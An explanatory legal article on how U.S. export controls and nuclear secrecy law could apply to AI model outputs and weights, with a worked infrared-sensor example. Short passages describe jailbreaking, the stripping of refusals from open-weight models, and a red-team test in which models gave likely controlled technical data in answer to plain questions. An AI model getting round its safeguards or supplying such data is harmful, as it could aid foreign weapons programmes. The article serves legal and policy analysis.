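# Export controls, nuclear secrecy law and AI-generated weapons information

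## Which laws restrict technical information, and why might they reach an AI model?

United States law limits who may receive certain technical information about weapons and sensitive technology. Some of these limits apply even when a private person developed the information without government help. Three bodies of law matter most. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of military equipment and of the information needed to make or use it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do the same for civilian goods, software and know-how, including "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about nuclear weapons, and about making the materials that go into them, as secret.

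Legislators and officials wrote these rules with people, documents and shipments in mind. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now write technical explanations, calculations and computer code for anyone with an account. If a model writes something that an engineer could not lawfully send abroad, it is unclear whether the law treats the two cases alike, or who would be responsible for any breach.

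### The three regimes

The Arms Export Control Act authorises the ITAR. The Act's main section, in title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the President designate "defense articles" and "defense services" and regulate their import and export. The designated items make up the United States Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) handles day-to-day administration, according to the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), which reorganised the rules.

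Much of the Munitions List is hardware, but the ITAR also control "technical data", which is roughly non-public information that someone would need to design, build, operate or repair a defense article. The definition in the eCFR's *Technical data* (from the government's online edition of federal regulations) includes blueprints, plans and instructions, so emailing a drawing can be an export, just as shipping hardware can.

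Unless the regulations provide otherwise, nobody outside the government may export a listed item without a licence for that export. The applicant has to name every consignee and freight forwarder, and officials must consider, among other things, whether the export would contribute to an arms race, aid the development of weapons of mass destruction or support international terrorism. An applicant therefore needs to know in advance what will be exported and to whom, but a company whose model answers strangers' questions in seconds usually knows neither.

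The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the EAR under several laws, as its *General Information* explains. The principal one today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter starts with BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which determines whether an item or activity is "subject to the EAR". If it is, whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item's place on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's counterpart to the Munitions List, and on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, gives an example in which the same information goes to three different recipients. A Canadian in Canada may be able to receive it without a licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may trigger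 controls, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be unlawful altogether.

Under the EAR, "technology" means the information a person needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The ITAR counterpart is "technical data", though the two definitions differ. The line between the regimes only roughly separates military from civilian goods. The EAR's Commerce Control List includes a "600 series" of military items, and classified information about those items counts as technical data under the ITAR.

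Both export regimes also apply inside the United States. If someone in Ohio shows controlled information to a foreign person (broadly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident), the law treats that as an export to the recipient's country, usually called a "deemed export". A Just Security article applies this to AI companies, many of whose technical staff are foreign nationals. If a foreign employee drew controlled information out of an unreleased model, the company could be in breach even if the information never left the building. The same conversation between two Americans in the United States generally needs no licence, because export rules restrict transfers to foreigners and do not make the information secret.

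The Atomic Energy Act, first passed by Congress in 1946, restricts nuclear information. *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the 1946 Act as continuing the rigid information controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The 1954 Act gives the Department of Energy government-wide authority over a category of information called "Restricted Data", according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The category covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. That exception is large, since the current regulations, in the eCFR's *Nuclear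 Classification and Declassification*, presume that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified.

Exporters apply for a licence to make a particular transfer, whereas access to Restricted Data requires a clearance, which is an official finding that a person is fit to receive secrets, and a need for the information at work. A clearance does not give its holder the right to publish. Anyone can propose that the Department declassify a piece of Restricted Data, but until that happens, disclosing it can be a crime whatever the recipient's nationality, because the offence in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* covers disclosure to "any individual or person" if the prosecutor also proves that the person disclosing it intended harm or had reason to expect it.

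| | What triggers the law | Public information | Disclosure inside the United States | Kind of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | Unlicensed export of technical data | Excluded if in the "public domain" | Restricted if the recipient is a foreign person | Criminal if wilful; civil fines |
| EAR | Export of controlled technology without a required licence | Excluded if "published" | Restricted if the recipient is a foreign person | Criminal if wilful; civil fines; loss of export rights |
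| Atomic Energy Act | Communication of Restricted Data | No automatic exclusion; a leak does not declassify | Restricted even between citizens | Criminal, with proof of intent or reason to expect harm; injunctions |

### Why these laws can bind people who never saw a government secret

Most official secrets in the United States fall outside these regimes and are secret because an official decided to classify them. *Classified National Security Information*, an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the proper authority must classify it. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall within one of eight subject categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If a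 contractor without classification authority produces something that seems to need protection, the contractor sends it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Weapons of mass destruction are among the eight categories, but information cannot be classified because of its subject alone. If a chemist with no government contract works out something dangerous at home from published papers, the order does not permit an official to classify it. For the most part, the chemist also has no duties under this system, unlike people who hold clearances or handle government documents.

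Export law has no such ownership requirement. Controls under the ITAR and the EAR depend on what the information can be used for and who will receive it, so the same chemist might need a licence before discussing the work with a colleague abroad. A firm that has never had a government contract can count as an exporter of technical data.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, contrasts ordinary secrets, which start out open until an official acts, with Restricted Data, which on the usual reading of the Act is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Under Department of Energy regulations, however, privately generated information becomes classified only after a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. The regulations still apply to any person who generates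 information with the potential to be Restricted Data, and they define a person to include companies and private institutions as well as individuals. The definition doesn't mention software, so if a model produces nuclear weapons information, any duty falls on the people and companies around the model.

### Models, weights and outputs

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which its developer adjusts during training on vast quantities of text. The weights determine how the model turns an input into a response, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Some passages of the training text can be recovered word for word, but much of what a model has learned is spread across the weights in a form that no one can read directly.

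A model responds to a user's request, called the prompt, by composing an output, such as text or code, piece by piece. It may reproduce a textbook explanation, or it may combine facts from scattered sources into a procedure that none of them contained. Such a combination matters to all three regimes because it can be sensitive even when every fact in it is public.

A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its business partners control. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts. The company can record what users ask, change the model, or cut them off. People can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

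Safeguards are measures that developers use to prevent harmful output. Developers may train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate filters over prompts and answers, or check who is using an account. None of these always works. Users can disguise a request or hide it inside a harmless-looking task, which is called "jailbreaking". Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70 per cent of the time, though that rate will differ between models and from year to year. Safeguards are much harder to maintain on open-weight models, because users can remove refusals by further training and run the model without the filters.

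### A controlled answer and a controlled model

The argument for applying these laws to AI is that they define restricted information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it. Technical data is information required for certain work on defense articles, so a missile guidance schematic would qualify whether an engineer or a model drew it. The EAR also defines technology by its content, and the Department of Energy's regulations define information as facts, data or knowledge, separate from the medium that holds it. Just Security contributors who work with the Law Reform Institute conclude on this basis that existing export law clearly can cover AI output.

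The institute also tested whether models produce such material in practice. Working with an expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether items fell under the ITAR, it questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers across several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that probably qualified as technical data in at least one category. The result is more striking because the testers used plain questions and no jailbreaks. However, they built nothing to check whether the answers were accurate, they withheld the categories for security reasons, and the judgement that the answers "likely" qualified was theirs, not the agency's. The test is decent evidence that the problem is real, but it did not measure how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

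DDTC and BIS had issued no authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security published the article, and no appellate court appears to have applied the ITAR, the EAR or the Atomic Energy Act to a model's output. The conclusion that these laws apply is therefore an interpretation of their text, and a fairly natural one based on the definitions alone. But much also depends on the exclusions for public information, who the exporter is, the defendant's state of mind and the constitutional protection of speech.

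How a law applies also depends on whether the government is trying to control a particular answer or the model itself. For an answer, the relevant facts are what it contains, who received it and whether the same information was already public. If the government is controlling the model because of what it is able to write, a ban on sending it abroad could apply even if nobody had ever asked it about a weapon.

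Export controls can apply separately to a model's weights and to its outputs, though discussions of AI and export control often conflate the two. A model's ability to produce a controlled schematic does not make its weights a controlled schematic. A developer might have every right to sell access to a closed model and still breach the ITAR when the model returns technical data to a user overseas. BIS could also require a licence to export a set of weights even though nearly all of the model's output is harmless.

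Access to a model's weights also poses different practical risks from access to its outputs. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it and study how it works. Someone who wants one piece of controlled information may need only a web browser, and securing the weights won't stop them. Filters can help control a closed model's answers but offer little protection once the weights are public. Zhang and Henderson therefore suggest that the Atomic Energy Act may treat closed and open models differently. If a developer can stop a closed model from disclosing nuclear secrets, perhaps only its outputs could be Restricted Data, whereas open weights from which the public can extract such secrets might be Restricted Data themselves.

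## When is a model's answer controlled technical data or technology?

A model's answer is export-controlled when it contains information needed for certain work on a controlled item, in enough detail to count, and no exclusion applies. Classification starts with the item, because the same advice on grinding a lens could concern a weapon sight or a school microscope. The exporter checks the Munitions List first, then the Commerce Control List if the item isn't there.

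### Technical data under the ITAR

The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* describes how an exporter searches the Munitions List, first picking a category based on an item's general characteristics and then looking for an entry that matches its particular features. Some entries name an item, while others are catch-alls for anything "specially designed" for a stated purpose. A category usually begins with finished equipment, continues through major systems and parts, and ends with the technical data and defense services "directly related" to the articles in it. An answer about an item that is not on the list is normally not technical data, even if the answer looks alarming. The exception is Category XXI, to which the State Department can assign an unlisted item that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage.

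If the item is on the list, the next step is to check the definition of technical data in section 120.33. (Commentary written before the State Department reorganised the rules in 2022 cites the definition at section 120.10, which now introduces the Munitions List.) The main branch of the definition covers information "required" for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance or modification of a defense article. An explanation of how to fix a listed device can therefore qualify as readily as a blueprint for building one. Separate branches cover classified information about defense articles, information under an invention secrecy order (which bars an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application), and software directly related to defense articles.

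Section 120.33 does not specify how necessary information must be to count as "required". On a narrow reading, information is required only if the work could not go ahead without it. A broad reading would include anything a competent engineer would want to have for the work. The EAR's detailed definition of the same word is a sensible guide, but BIS wrote it for different rules, and DDTC need not follow it.

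The same section of the eCFR lists exclusions from the definition. It excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that are commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities. It also excludes basic marketing information about what an article does, general descriptions of a system, and information in the "public domain", a term with its own conditions. To qualify for the exclusion for principles, material must be both general and commonly taught. A lecture on optics stays outside the definition even if a weapons designer asked for it. A little-known technique for making one listed component does not qualify for the exclusion just because a model can explain it in simple language.

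An exporter who can't settle the classification may ask DDTC for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a formal ruling on whether the Munitions List covers an article or service. DDTC consults other departments, including Defense and Commerce, where appropriate, and considers the article's form, fit, function and performance. It has 10 working days to give a preliminary response, and an applicant who has no final ruling after 45 days may ask for faster handling. This process is too slow for individual chatbot answers, though it suits a product that a firm expects to sell for years. Even without a formal ruling, classifying technical information typically takes an expert hours, according to Just Security.

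### Tailored help as a defense service

Just Security compares a sufficiently capable model to an on-call technical consultant who can rework a design, find a fault and tailor an explanation to the person asking. The ITAR regulate that sort of help as a "defense service", separately from technical data.

The eCFR's *Defense service* defines the term to include furnishing assistance to foreign persons with activities such as the design, production, repair or use of defense articles, furnishing them with technical data, and giving military training to foreign forces. Because the definition lists assistance and technical data separately, help can be a defense service even if it contains no technical data. Suppose a foreign engineer gives a model test results from a listed radar, and the model uses textbook signal processing to work out why the radar is failing. The engineer has received assistance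 with repairing a defense article, even if every principle in the answer is commonly taught in universities.

This reading is plausible but uncertain. "Furnishing" suggests that somebody is doing the helping, and a company selling general access to a chatbot may not know that a radar is involved. But the definition does not require knowledge and has no exception for automated help. The answer matters because a company needs DDTC's approval before it furnishes a defense service, and must also register with DDTC if it is in the business of doing so. Furnishing a defense service once is enough to count as being in the business.

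The training branch covers correspondence courses, publications, "media of all kinds" and military advice. Whether it applies depends on the recipient. A model's answers might fall under it if a foreign army unit used the model to instruct its recruits, but would not if a foreign student asked about the history of tactics.

In July 2024 the State Department proposed a new definition in the Federal Register (2024) that would expressly list "consulting" as a form of assistance. The department called this a clarification of existing controls and said it had never understood training to mean only direct instruction. Giving a foreign person the tools or means to conduct training would count too. The proposal also named the "disabling" and "degradation" of defense articles, including through cyber services, which the department believed the current definition already covered. None of this wording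 was in the regulation in June 2026, but the department's explanation is still useful evidence of how it reads the present text, and it favours treating interactive technical help as a service.

The EAR regulate help more selectively. One set of EAR rules applies to the activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world. Under these rules, a U.S. person needs authorisation for any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. A researcher who tests whether a model can be coaxed into describing steps towards such a weapon might worry about this requirement. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that good-faith testing is not such assistance, which is surely the better reading, but they want BIS to confirm it.

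### Technology under the EAR

An answer about an item outside the Munitions List goes through a longer sequence of tests, most of them in BIS's published definitions. "Technology" is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can take any form, including speech, formulae, tables, design files and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Most substantive technical explanations would meet this definition, but the remaining tests still matter because much technology needs no licence for most destinations.

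The General Technology Note, in BIS's *General Technology and Software Notes*, is the main limit on what technology the Commerce Control List covers. It applies the list's restrictions to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. "Required" means only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list.

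BIS explains this with an imaginary product, X, which the list controls if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C can make a version that reaches 399 megahertz, and adding methods D and E raises that to 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though making the controlled version also takes A, B and C. A model could therefore describe most of the production process without disclosing anything that the entry for X controls, then disclose controlled technology by adding one sentence about method D.

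Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product remains controlled even when someone applies it to a product at a lower level of control. A model that recommends Method D for a cheap, less strictly controlled version of X therefore still discloses controlled technology.

Some entries on the Commerce Control List have no numerical threshold. BIS gives the example of military aircraft that are listed because they are specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making these aircraft military counts as "required", "regardless of significance". Technology that civil and military aircraft share may not qualify, even if it is important.

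BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Because the definition joins these with "and", an answer that only explains how to operate a machine is arguably not "use" technology, unless the list entry names operation separately. Under the ITAR, information required just to operate a defense article counts as technical data.

The last step is to find the entry that covers the information. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 6E992. The first digit gives the broad category and the letter gives the type of item, with "E" for technology and "D" for software. Information that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is classed as EAR99, which carries the lightest controls. Even so, Steptoe's *AI and National Security Law* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that some organisations on the Entity List, which BIS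 uses to restrict exports to named recipients, may not receive anything subject to the EAR without a licence. EAR99 information is still subject to the EAR, whereas "published" information generally is not.

Information about a component can fall under a different regime from the finished product. If a manufacturer installs a part on the Commerce Control List in an aircraft on the Munitions List, unclassified information required to make the part generally stays under the EAR. Technical data about an ITAR component likewise stays under the ITAR even if the factory makes the component with EAR-controlled machines. Two questions about the same organism could also fall to different agencies. Bloomfield and colleagues describe proprietary information on producing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins as falling under the EAR, and information about agents specifically designed or modified for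 military purposes as falling under the ITAR.

A model can also change an item's classification during a conversation. Under the EAR, modifying a design creates a new item, and the technology for the modified design belongs to that new item. If a user uploads the design of an ordinary product and asks for better performance, and the model's changes take the product past a control threshold, the changes responsible could be controlled technology even though the uploaded design was not.

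Computer code is partly covered by separate rules. The ITAR treat software directly related to a defense article as technical data, whereas the Commerce Control List has its own software entries. Many of these apply only to software "specially designed" for a listed item. Software developed for general use, with no particular product in mind, can be excluded if documents from the time of development show that this was the intent. If a model wrote the code, the conversation log might serve as that document. It would support the exclusion if the user had asked for a general image-processing routine, but would undermine it if the user had named a controlled camera.

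### Three answers about an infrared sensor

Suppose a company makes an infrared sensor in two versions. The military version is on the Munitions List, and the commercial version is on the Commerce Control List because its sensitivity exceeds a certain level. A foreign user asks a model about the sensor and receives an answer at one of three levels of detail.

The principle answer is that warm objects give off infrared light, which a lens can focus onto a detector. The trade-off answer is that cooling a detector reduces noise but adds weight and uses power, and that a bigger lens gathers more light but makes the device bulkier. The production answer contains the materials, process settings and alignment method for manufacturing this sensor so that it reaches its full sensitivity. The table assumes that the production details are not already public.

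| Answer | ITAR, for the military version | EAR, for the commercial version |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Not technical data, because it is general science that universities commonly teach | Not "required" for the controlled sensitivity, and normally outside the EAR as published information |
| Trade-off | Probably not technical data, because it is general engineering or a general system description | Equally true of uncontrolled sensors, so not "required"; EAR99 at most |
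| Production | Technical data | Controlled technology, for the steps responsible for the sensitivity |

Even the production answer is only partly controlled under the EAR. Instructions for cleaning the workbench or gluing the housing also apply to a cheap sensor, so they are like methods A, B and C in BIS's example, while the step that makes the detector unusually sensitive is like method D. The ITAR definition has no such example, and a cautious exporter would probably treat the whole production answer as technical data.

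The trade-off answer is the hardest to classify because small changes could put it in a different category. If the user gives the military version's weight limit and the model recommends a particular cooling arrangement for it, the answer becomes design advice for a listed article rather than a general account of how sensors behave. That makes it a strong candidate for a defense service, whether or not it includes technical data. Steptoe attributes the difficulty to the amount of detail, since a model may combine high-level descriptions that are not "technology" into something specific enough to qualify. Steptoe's example is technology for certain optical sensors under ECCN 6E992.

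Long conversations make classification harder. Twenty answers could each offer a modest refinement and together amount to a production plan. Both definitions refer to "information" without specifying whether to classify one message or the whole exchange. The whole exchange seems the better unit, because otherwise a user could avoid the rules by asking for a drawing one line at a time. However, a filter that checks each answer separately would miss the combined result.

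### Information without a human author

Both definitions depend on content and neither mentions an author. Under the EAR, the form of the information is also irrelevant. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a law-firm article, similarly classifies training data by its informational content, not its file type. The focus on content follows from the purpose of the controls, since a workable production method helps a foreign weapons programme equally regardless of its origin. A rule limited to human authors would also be easy to evade, because an engineer could have a model draft the document.

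Steptoe considers it at least theoretically possible that a model could produce a controlled answer even if none of its training data was controlled, though in 2024 the firm doubted that existing BIS guidance would support treating a mere rearrangement of public facts as controlled. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. The request suggests that the company thought material from such testing might be controlled.

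Origin still matters under the EAR because technology must be "subject to the EAR" before any ECCN applies. Information in the United States usually meets that condition, and so does American technology abroad. Steptoe describes a harder case, a model that runs entirely outside the United States on foreign servers and has no controlled American material in its training data. Its answers might not be subject to the EAR, however detailed they were. If the training data did include controlled American technology, an exporter might have to compare the value of the American content with the value of the whole under the *de minimis* rule. That calculation works for a machine with a parts list, but when an answer draws on millions of documents, it may be impossible to tell which ones contributed, let alone what each was worth.

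### What the Law Reform Institute's tests add

Under these definitions, a model's answer could be controlled. The Law Reform Institute's tests, published in 2025, are still the best public evidence that models produce such answers. Every model tested produced likely technical data in at least one Munitions List category.

It is easy to read too much into that result. A model could have produced it by giving controlled information in one category and none in the rest, and the article in Just Security doesn't say how many questions were asked or how many answers qualified. It also doesn't describe how the expert ruled out general principles and earlier publication, the exclusions most likely to take a chatbot's answer outside the controls. The tests covered only the ITAR, so they give no direct evidence about the EAR, where the "required" test might exclude much of what a model writes. Outsiders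 can't repeat the work because the categories are secret.

The tests may also understate the problem, because they used no jailbreaks and covered only models publicly available in 2025. The institute expected the controlled information available from leading models to become broader, more sensitive and more accurate if progress continued. It presented the tests as a proof of concept, for which one positive result per model is enough.

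### Wrong and incomplete answers

The institute did not test the answers by building anything, and models do invent figures and steps, so some of the "likely" technical data may have been wrong. Neither regulation expressly requires information to be accurate to be controlled.

A developer has some room to argue that false information is not controlled, because technical data must be "required" for work on a defense article and technology must be "necessary" for work on an item. Nobody needs a false measurement to build a sensor, and it would be strange to call an entire production method necessary for production if a model invented it and it could never work.

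That argument is much weaker when part of the answer is right. The EAR definition of "required" applies to portions of technology, so a correct and decisive step remains controlled even if the next step is wrong. Both regimes also cover development, when engineers routinely work from flawed drawings. A foreign engineer with some experience might correct a wrong temperature in an afternoon and keep the rest. It would also be reckless for a company to rely on its model's errors, since testing an answer could mean building the item.

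Incomplete answers are easier to classify, and the test is whether the fragment is specific to the controlled item. In BIS's example, methods D and E produce nothing without A, B and C, but are still "required" technology. An answer that disclosed only method D would probably qualify too, because D is one of the two methods that BIS identifies as responsible for the controlled performance. "Cool the detector" is too general to meet the definitions, but one exact setting from the sensor's production process could be controlled technology.

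Bad advice raises a slightly different problem under the defense service rule, which covers furnishing "assistance" whether or not it succeeds. A human consultant who helped a foreign manufacturer redesign a listed sensor without a license could hardly use incompetence as a defense. If a model's tailored help can be a defense service at all, a mistake in the redesign probably wouldn't take it outside the rule.

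## Does it matter that the information is already public?

Public information ("public domain" in the ITAR, "published" in the EAR) usually falls outside both export regimes, even if it would help someone build a weapon. Contributors to Just Security explain that controlling widely available information would be futile and would hamper research and public debate.

Chatbots learn largely from public text, so most of their technical answers probably fall outside the rules under these exclusions. But both exclusions depend on where the information appeared before, which a chatbot's answer rarely shows.

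### What counts as public

Section 120.34 of the ITAR, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), covers information that is published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight routes:

- sales at newsstands and bookstores
- subscriptions open to anyone
- second-class mailing privileges, a postal category for periodicals
- libraries open to the public
- patents available at any patent office
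- unlimited distribution at conferences, trade shows and similar events in the United States that the public can attend
- public release in any form, once the responsible government agency has approved it
- fundamental research at American universities

"Public domain" does not have its copyright meaning here. A textbook under copyright qualifies if bookstores sell it.

The EAR definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published*, gives a general test, then examples. Unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples follow "such as", so other ways of making information public can also count.

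| | ITAR "public domain" | EAR "published" |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Eight listed routes | General test with examples |
| Public websites | Not listed | Listed |
| Conferences | Only in the United States | Anywhere, if open to the interested public |
| Manuscript sent to a journal | Not listed | Counts if the author intends publication |
| Public release in any other form | Needs an agency's approval | Needs no approval |
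| Fundamental research | Accredited American universities | Any researchers who are free to publish |

The EAR definition has two exceptions. Published encryption software under ECCN 5D002 stays under the regulations unless it meets further conditions. Certain files for producing firearms also stay under the regulations if someone has posted them online in a form ready for a machine tool or 3D printer. The exclusion would not cover a model's word-for-word copy of such a file, no matter how many websites already carried it.

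The disagreement over whether websites count as public domain matters most for AI because so much training text comes from the web. According to Export Law Blog, DDTC once refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain because the definition does not mention the internet. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)*, a guide for its staff, counts openly accessible websites as public domain. The regulation doesn't contain those words, though the guide's reading may be a sensible view of what "public" ought to mean today. A trial judge took a middle position in 2019, accepting that a library can exist online but declining to treat the whole internet as one.

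Suppose an enthusiast's website is the only public source for a step in making the infrared sensor from the previous section. The step counts as published for the commercial version, which the EAR cover, but it may still count as technical data for the military version, which the ITAR cover.

### Research that nobody has published yet

Both regimes also exclude the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The ITAR version covers basic and applied research in science and engineering at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A university loses the exclusion if it or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches specific controls on access to the results and their dissemination.

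The ITAR's exclusion for university research does not cover research at an AI company's laboratory, however open the company is. But once a paper appears in a journal that anyone can buy, the information in it can qualify as public domain under the ITAR's provision for publications sold by subscription.

The EAR version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, has no such institutional test. Companies can use it if they intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They can still use it if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or if researchers briefly delay publication to protect a patent. It does not matter whether a journal accepts the work, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

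If researchers decide to keep results restricted or proprietary, the technology in them becomes subject to the EAR, provided it is otherwise within the regulations' scope. This is awkward for safety testing, because a company that discovers its model can write out a dangerous production method will normally keep the method to itself and so give up the exclusion.

The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not technology released to researchers so that they can do the work. If a foreign doctoral student at an American university asks a model for help with an experiment, the student's results may be fundamental research, but the model's answer looks more like an input. The EAR do treat material submitted to researchers doing fundamental research as published if the sender intends it to become public once it is accepted for publication or presentation. A company that answers millions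 of private prompts would struggle to show that it intended this.

### The 2015 proposal to require approval

In June 2015 the State Department proposed to bring its definition closer to the EAR's. The proposed rules, published as *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have replaced the listed routes with a general test, giving public websites as an example. The department said the existing list was "unnecessarily limiting in scope" given how quickly media were changing.

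Unlike the EAR, the proposal would also have excluded technical data from the public domain if someone had made it public without authorisation from DDTC, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, the relevant government contracting body or another official with authority to allow its release. This would have applied even if the government had not paid for the work, so an engineer who developed technical data privately would have needed approval before presenting it at a conference, publishing it in a journal or posting it online.

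People who repeated information that someone else had released without approval would have broken the rules only if they knew the release was unapproved. But the department could notify a person that approval was missing, after which that person could not lawfully pass the material on, even if others could still read it in a library.

The proposal responded to a serious concern. If everyone is free to distribute a leaked design once it reaches a library shelf, one person's breach permanently removes the control. But a reader has no practical way to find out whether an official approved a book's contents. The proposal would also have required a government licence for a great deal of private technical writing, which raises First Amendment problems. DDTC received approximately 12,787 comments on the proposal, according to *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016).

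The department said the approval requirement was "not new" and merely made an existing rule explicit. Export Law Blog disputed this, pointing out that the government had taken a very different position in *Bernstein*, a 1996 encryption case.

The State Department never adopted the new definition, so the ITAR gained neither the approval requirement nor the reference to websites. BIS, which had published a companion proposal, did finalise its definitions of "published" and "fundamental research" in June 2016. The changes the two agencies made together that month concerned terms such as "export" and "release", according to Steptoe's *BIS and DDTC finalize export control definitions*.

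The "not new" claim had already led to a lawsuit. Stagg, P.C., a law firm specialising in export controls, wanted to use published technical data as teaching examples at conferences and on its website. It feared prosecution because the government had not authorised the data's release. In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that nothing in the ITAR requires prior approval for information to count as public domain. The 2015 notice therefore "has no effect" where it contradicts the regulation. According to Courthouse News, the State Department had by then posted an answer on its website accepting that people may republish information from library books without approval.

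The judgment protects people who republish technical data. It offers much less protection to someone who puts the data on a public website for the first time, because data enters the public domain only through one of the listed routes. Official release is one of those routes, but it needs approval from the right agency. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the State Department considers that agency to be DDTC for items on the Munitions List and usually the Department of Energy for the nuclear fuel cycle.

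### Copies and summaries

A model's answer may copy one public source almost word for word, summarise one source, combine facts scattered across many, or give a new result that no source contains. Contributors to Just Security give three reasons why the exclusions may not cover an answer: the model may have synthesised something new, its sources may not have been made public through the required routes, and a private reply to one user is not publication.

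Copying is the easiest case. If a model repeats a page from a book sold in bookstores, the information remains in the "public domain" under the ITAR and "published" under the EAR. The Second Circuit held that republished material need not be an exact reproduction, so Stagg could change the typeface, shorten the text or print several extracts together without a licence.

The exclusions depend on whether the information is already public, so it doesn't matter here that the reply goes to one person. Similarly, a bookseller who mails one copy of a textbook to a customer abroad isn't publishing it, but the textbook is already public. Sending the reply to only one person does matter when it contains something that was not public before, because showing it to a single user does not make it public.

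The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, notes that under BIS's 2016 rule "potential access" to technology is not a release of it. If an answer that nobody has yet requested has not been released, it is difficult to argue that the developer has already published it by making it generally accessible to anybody with an account.

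Even an exact copy of a passage may not count as public, because the rules require information to have been made public in certain ways. A model may have learned the passage from a website, which is enough under the EAR but perhaps not under the ITAR, or from a confidential manual that was never public. A web page may also have disappeared since the model was trained. The EAR definition covers technology that "has" been made available, which suggests that a deleted page still counts. The ITAR definition is in the present tense, so information that remains only in a model's weights might no longer qualify.

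Errors in copying public information could change its legal status. The Second Circuit distinguished changes in form from changes to the technical content of data about defense articles, and it considered that data changed in content "would no longer be public domain materials". A model that gets one measurement wrong has changed the content. It would be odd if a mistake turned public information into controlled information, and the developer could again argue that false information is not "required". Corrections are different, because a model that fixes a flaw in a published design may supply exactly what a foreign manufacturer needed.

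A summary of one public source should normally be excluded too. The rules control information, not wording, so a shorter or simpler account of published technology is still published technology. The risk comes from what a model adds while summarising. Models often fill gaps to make an explanation read smoothly, and a summary that supplies a process setting the source left out goes beyond that source.

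### New results

Models in 2026 do produce new research results, and a new result cannot have been public before the model wrote it. The point about private replies applies fully to such a result, and only the fundamental research rules might exempt it from control before publication.

New information isn't automatically controlled. A new theorem about prime numbers would normally be neither technical data nor controlled technology, but a new way to make an infrared sensor more sensitive could well be one or the other.

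The developer could try to solve the problem by publishing the result. Under the EAR, posting it on an open website would generally make it published from then on, but would not undo an earlier unlicensed release to the user. Under the ITAR, the posting could itself be an unlicensed export, since foreigners can read the website and posting there is not clearly one of the eight routes into the public domain. The State Department took the view in 2015 that a person can release technical data by posting it to the internet.

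### Can public facts add up to a controlled answer?

Synthesis is the hardest kind of output, and probably the most important, because it is what people use these models for. One paper might name the material for a detector, a patent might give a range of temperatures, and a conference talk might describe how to align the parts. A model could combine these public facts into step-by-step instructions for making one particular sensor, even though nobody has published those instructions.

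The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) responds to several commenters who had asked the department to confirm that a collection of public domain data is still public domain data. The department replied that a party can "seldom" combine such data for application to a defense article without using proprietary information or creating a data set that is not itself in the public domain.

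The Second Circuit held that "bare aggregation" does not remove information from the public domain, because each piece is still published and accessible when it appears beside the others. In a footnote, the court left open the government's narrower argument that aggregation creates new technical data when someone does it in order to apply the data to a defense article and has the expertise to do so. The judges did not need to decide this because Stagg's purposes were educational.

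A model's synthesis could closely fit the government's description, because a user who asks about a particular military sensor supplies the purpose and the model supplies something like expertise. It is less clear whose purpose should count. The government's test assumes that the person combining the facts has both the aim and the skill, but the developer offers a general service and may have no interest in sensors.

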